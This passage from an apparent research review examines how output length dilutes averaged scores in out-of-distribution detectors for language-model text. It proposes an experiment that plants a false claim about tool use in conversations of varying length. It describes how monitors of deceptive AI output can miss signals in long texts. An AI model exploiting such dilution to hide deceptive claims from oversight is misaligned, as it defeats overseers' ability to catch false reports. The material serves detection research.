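Long outputs can form a tight cluster just because they are long. If tokens were independent, averages over texts four times as long would have half the standard deviation, as in the example with one feature. A group of long, strange outputs could then rank as more normal than short, ordinary ones. Saghir's matched results show that this reversal can occur without a large difference in length, but in a test on unmatched outputs, length could also contribute.

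### Direct evidence on long outputs

There is little direct evidence about how length affects OOD detection on generated text. Feng and colleagues saw dilution in example conversations but did not vary their length. Hofmann and colleagues do not report accuracy by length, and Saghir tested inputs no longer than 512 tokens. Radvand and colleagues tested texts of different lengths and report good results at practical lengths, but their task was to identify the source of a whole text.

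Saghir cites Santilli and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that the length of generated answers can bias evaluations of uncertainty scores. Those scores are meant to predict whether an answer is wrong, not whether it is unfamiliar. Yiming Wang and colleagues introduced the original TV-Score in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, where answers can have many steps. Saghir's length-matched results for the adapted version do not carry over to those answers.

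The dilution formula therefore rests mostly on arithmetic, with some support from tool deception. A researcher could test it by inserting the same false claim about a tool into conversations of 200, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, setting a separate threshold for each length on normal conversations, and comparing the recall of different pooling rules. If dilution is the main problem, recall from averaging should fall as conversations get longer, while recall from scoring only the final reply should stay about the same. If both methods fail even at 200 tokens, the false claim probably does not produce an unusual signal in the language model, even without dilution.
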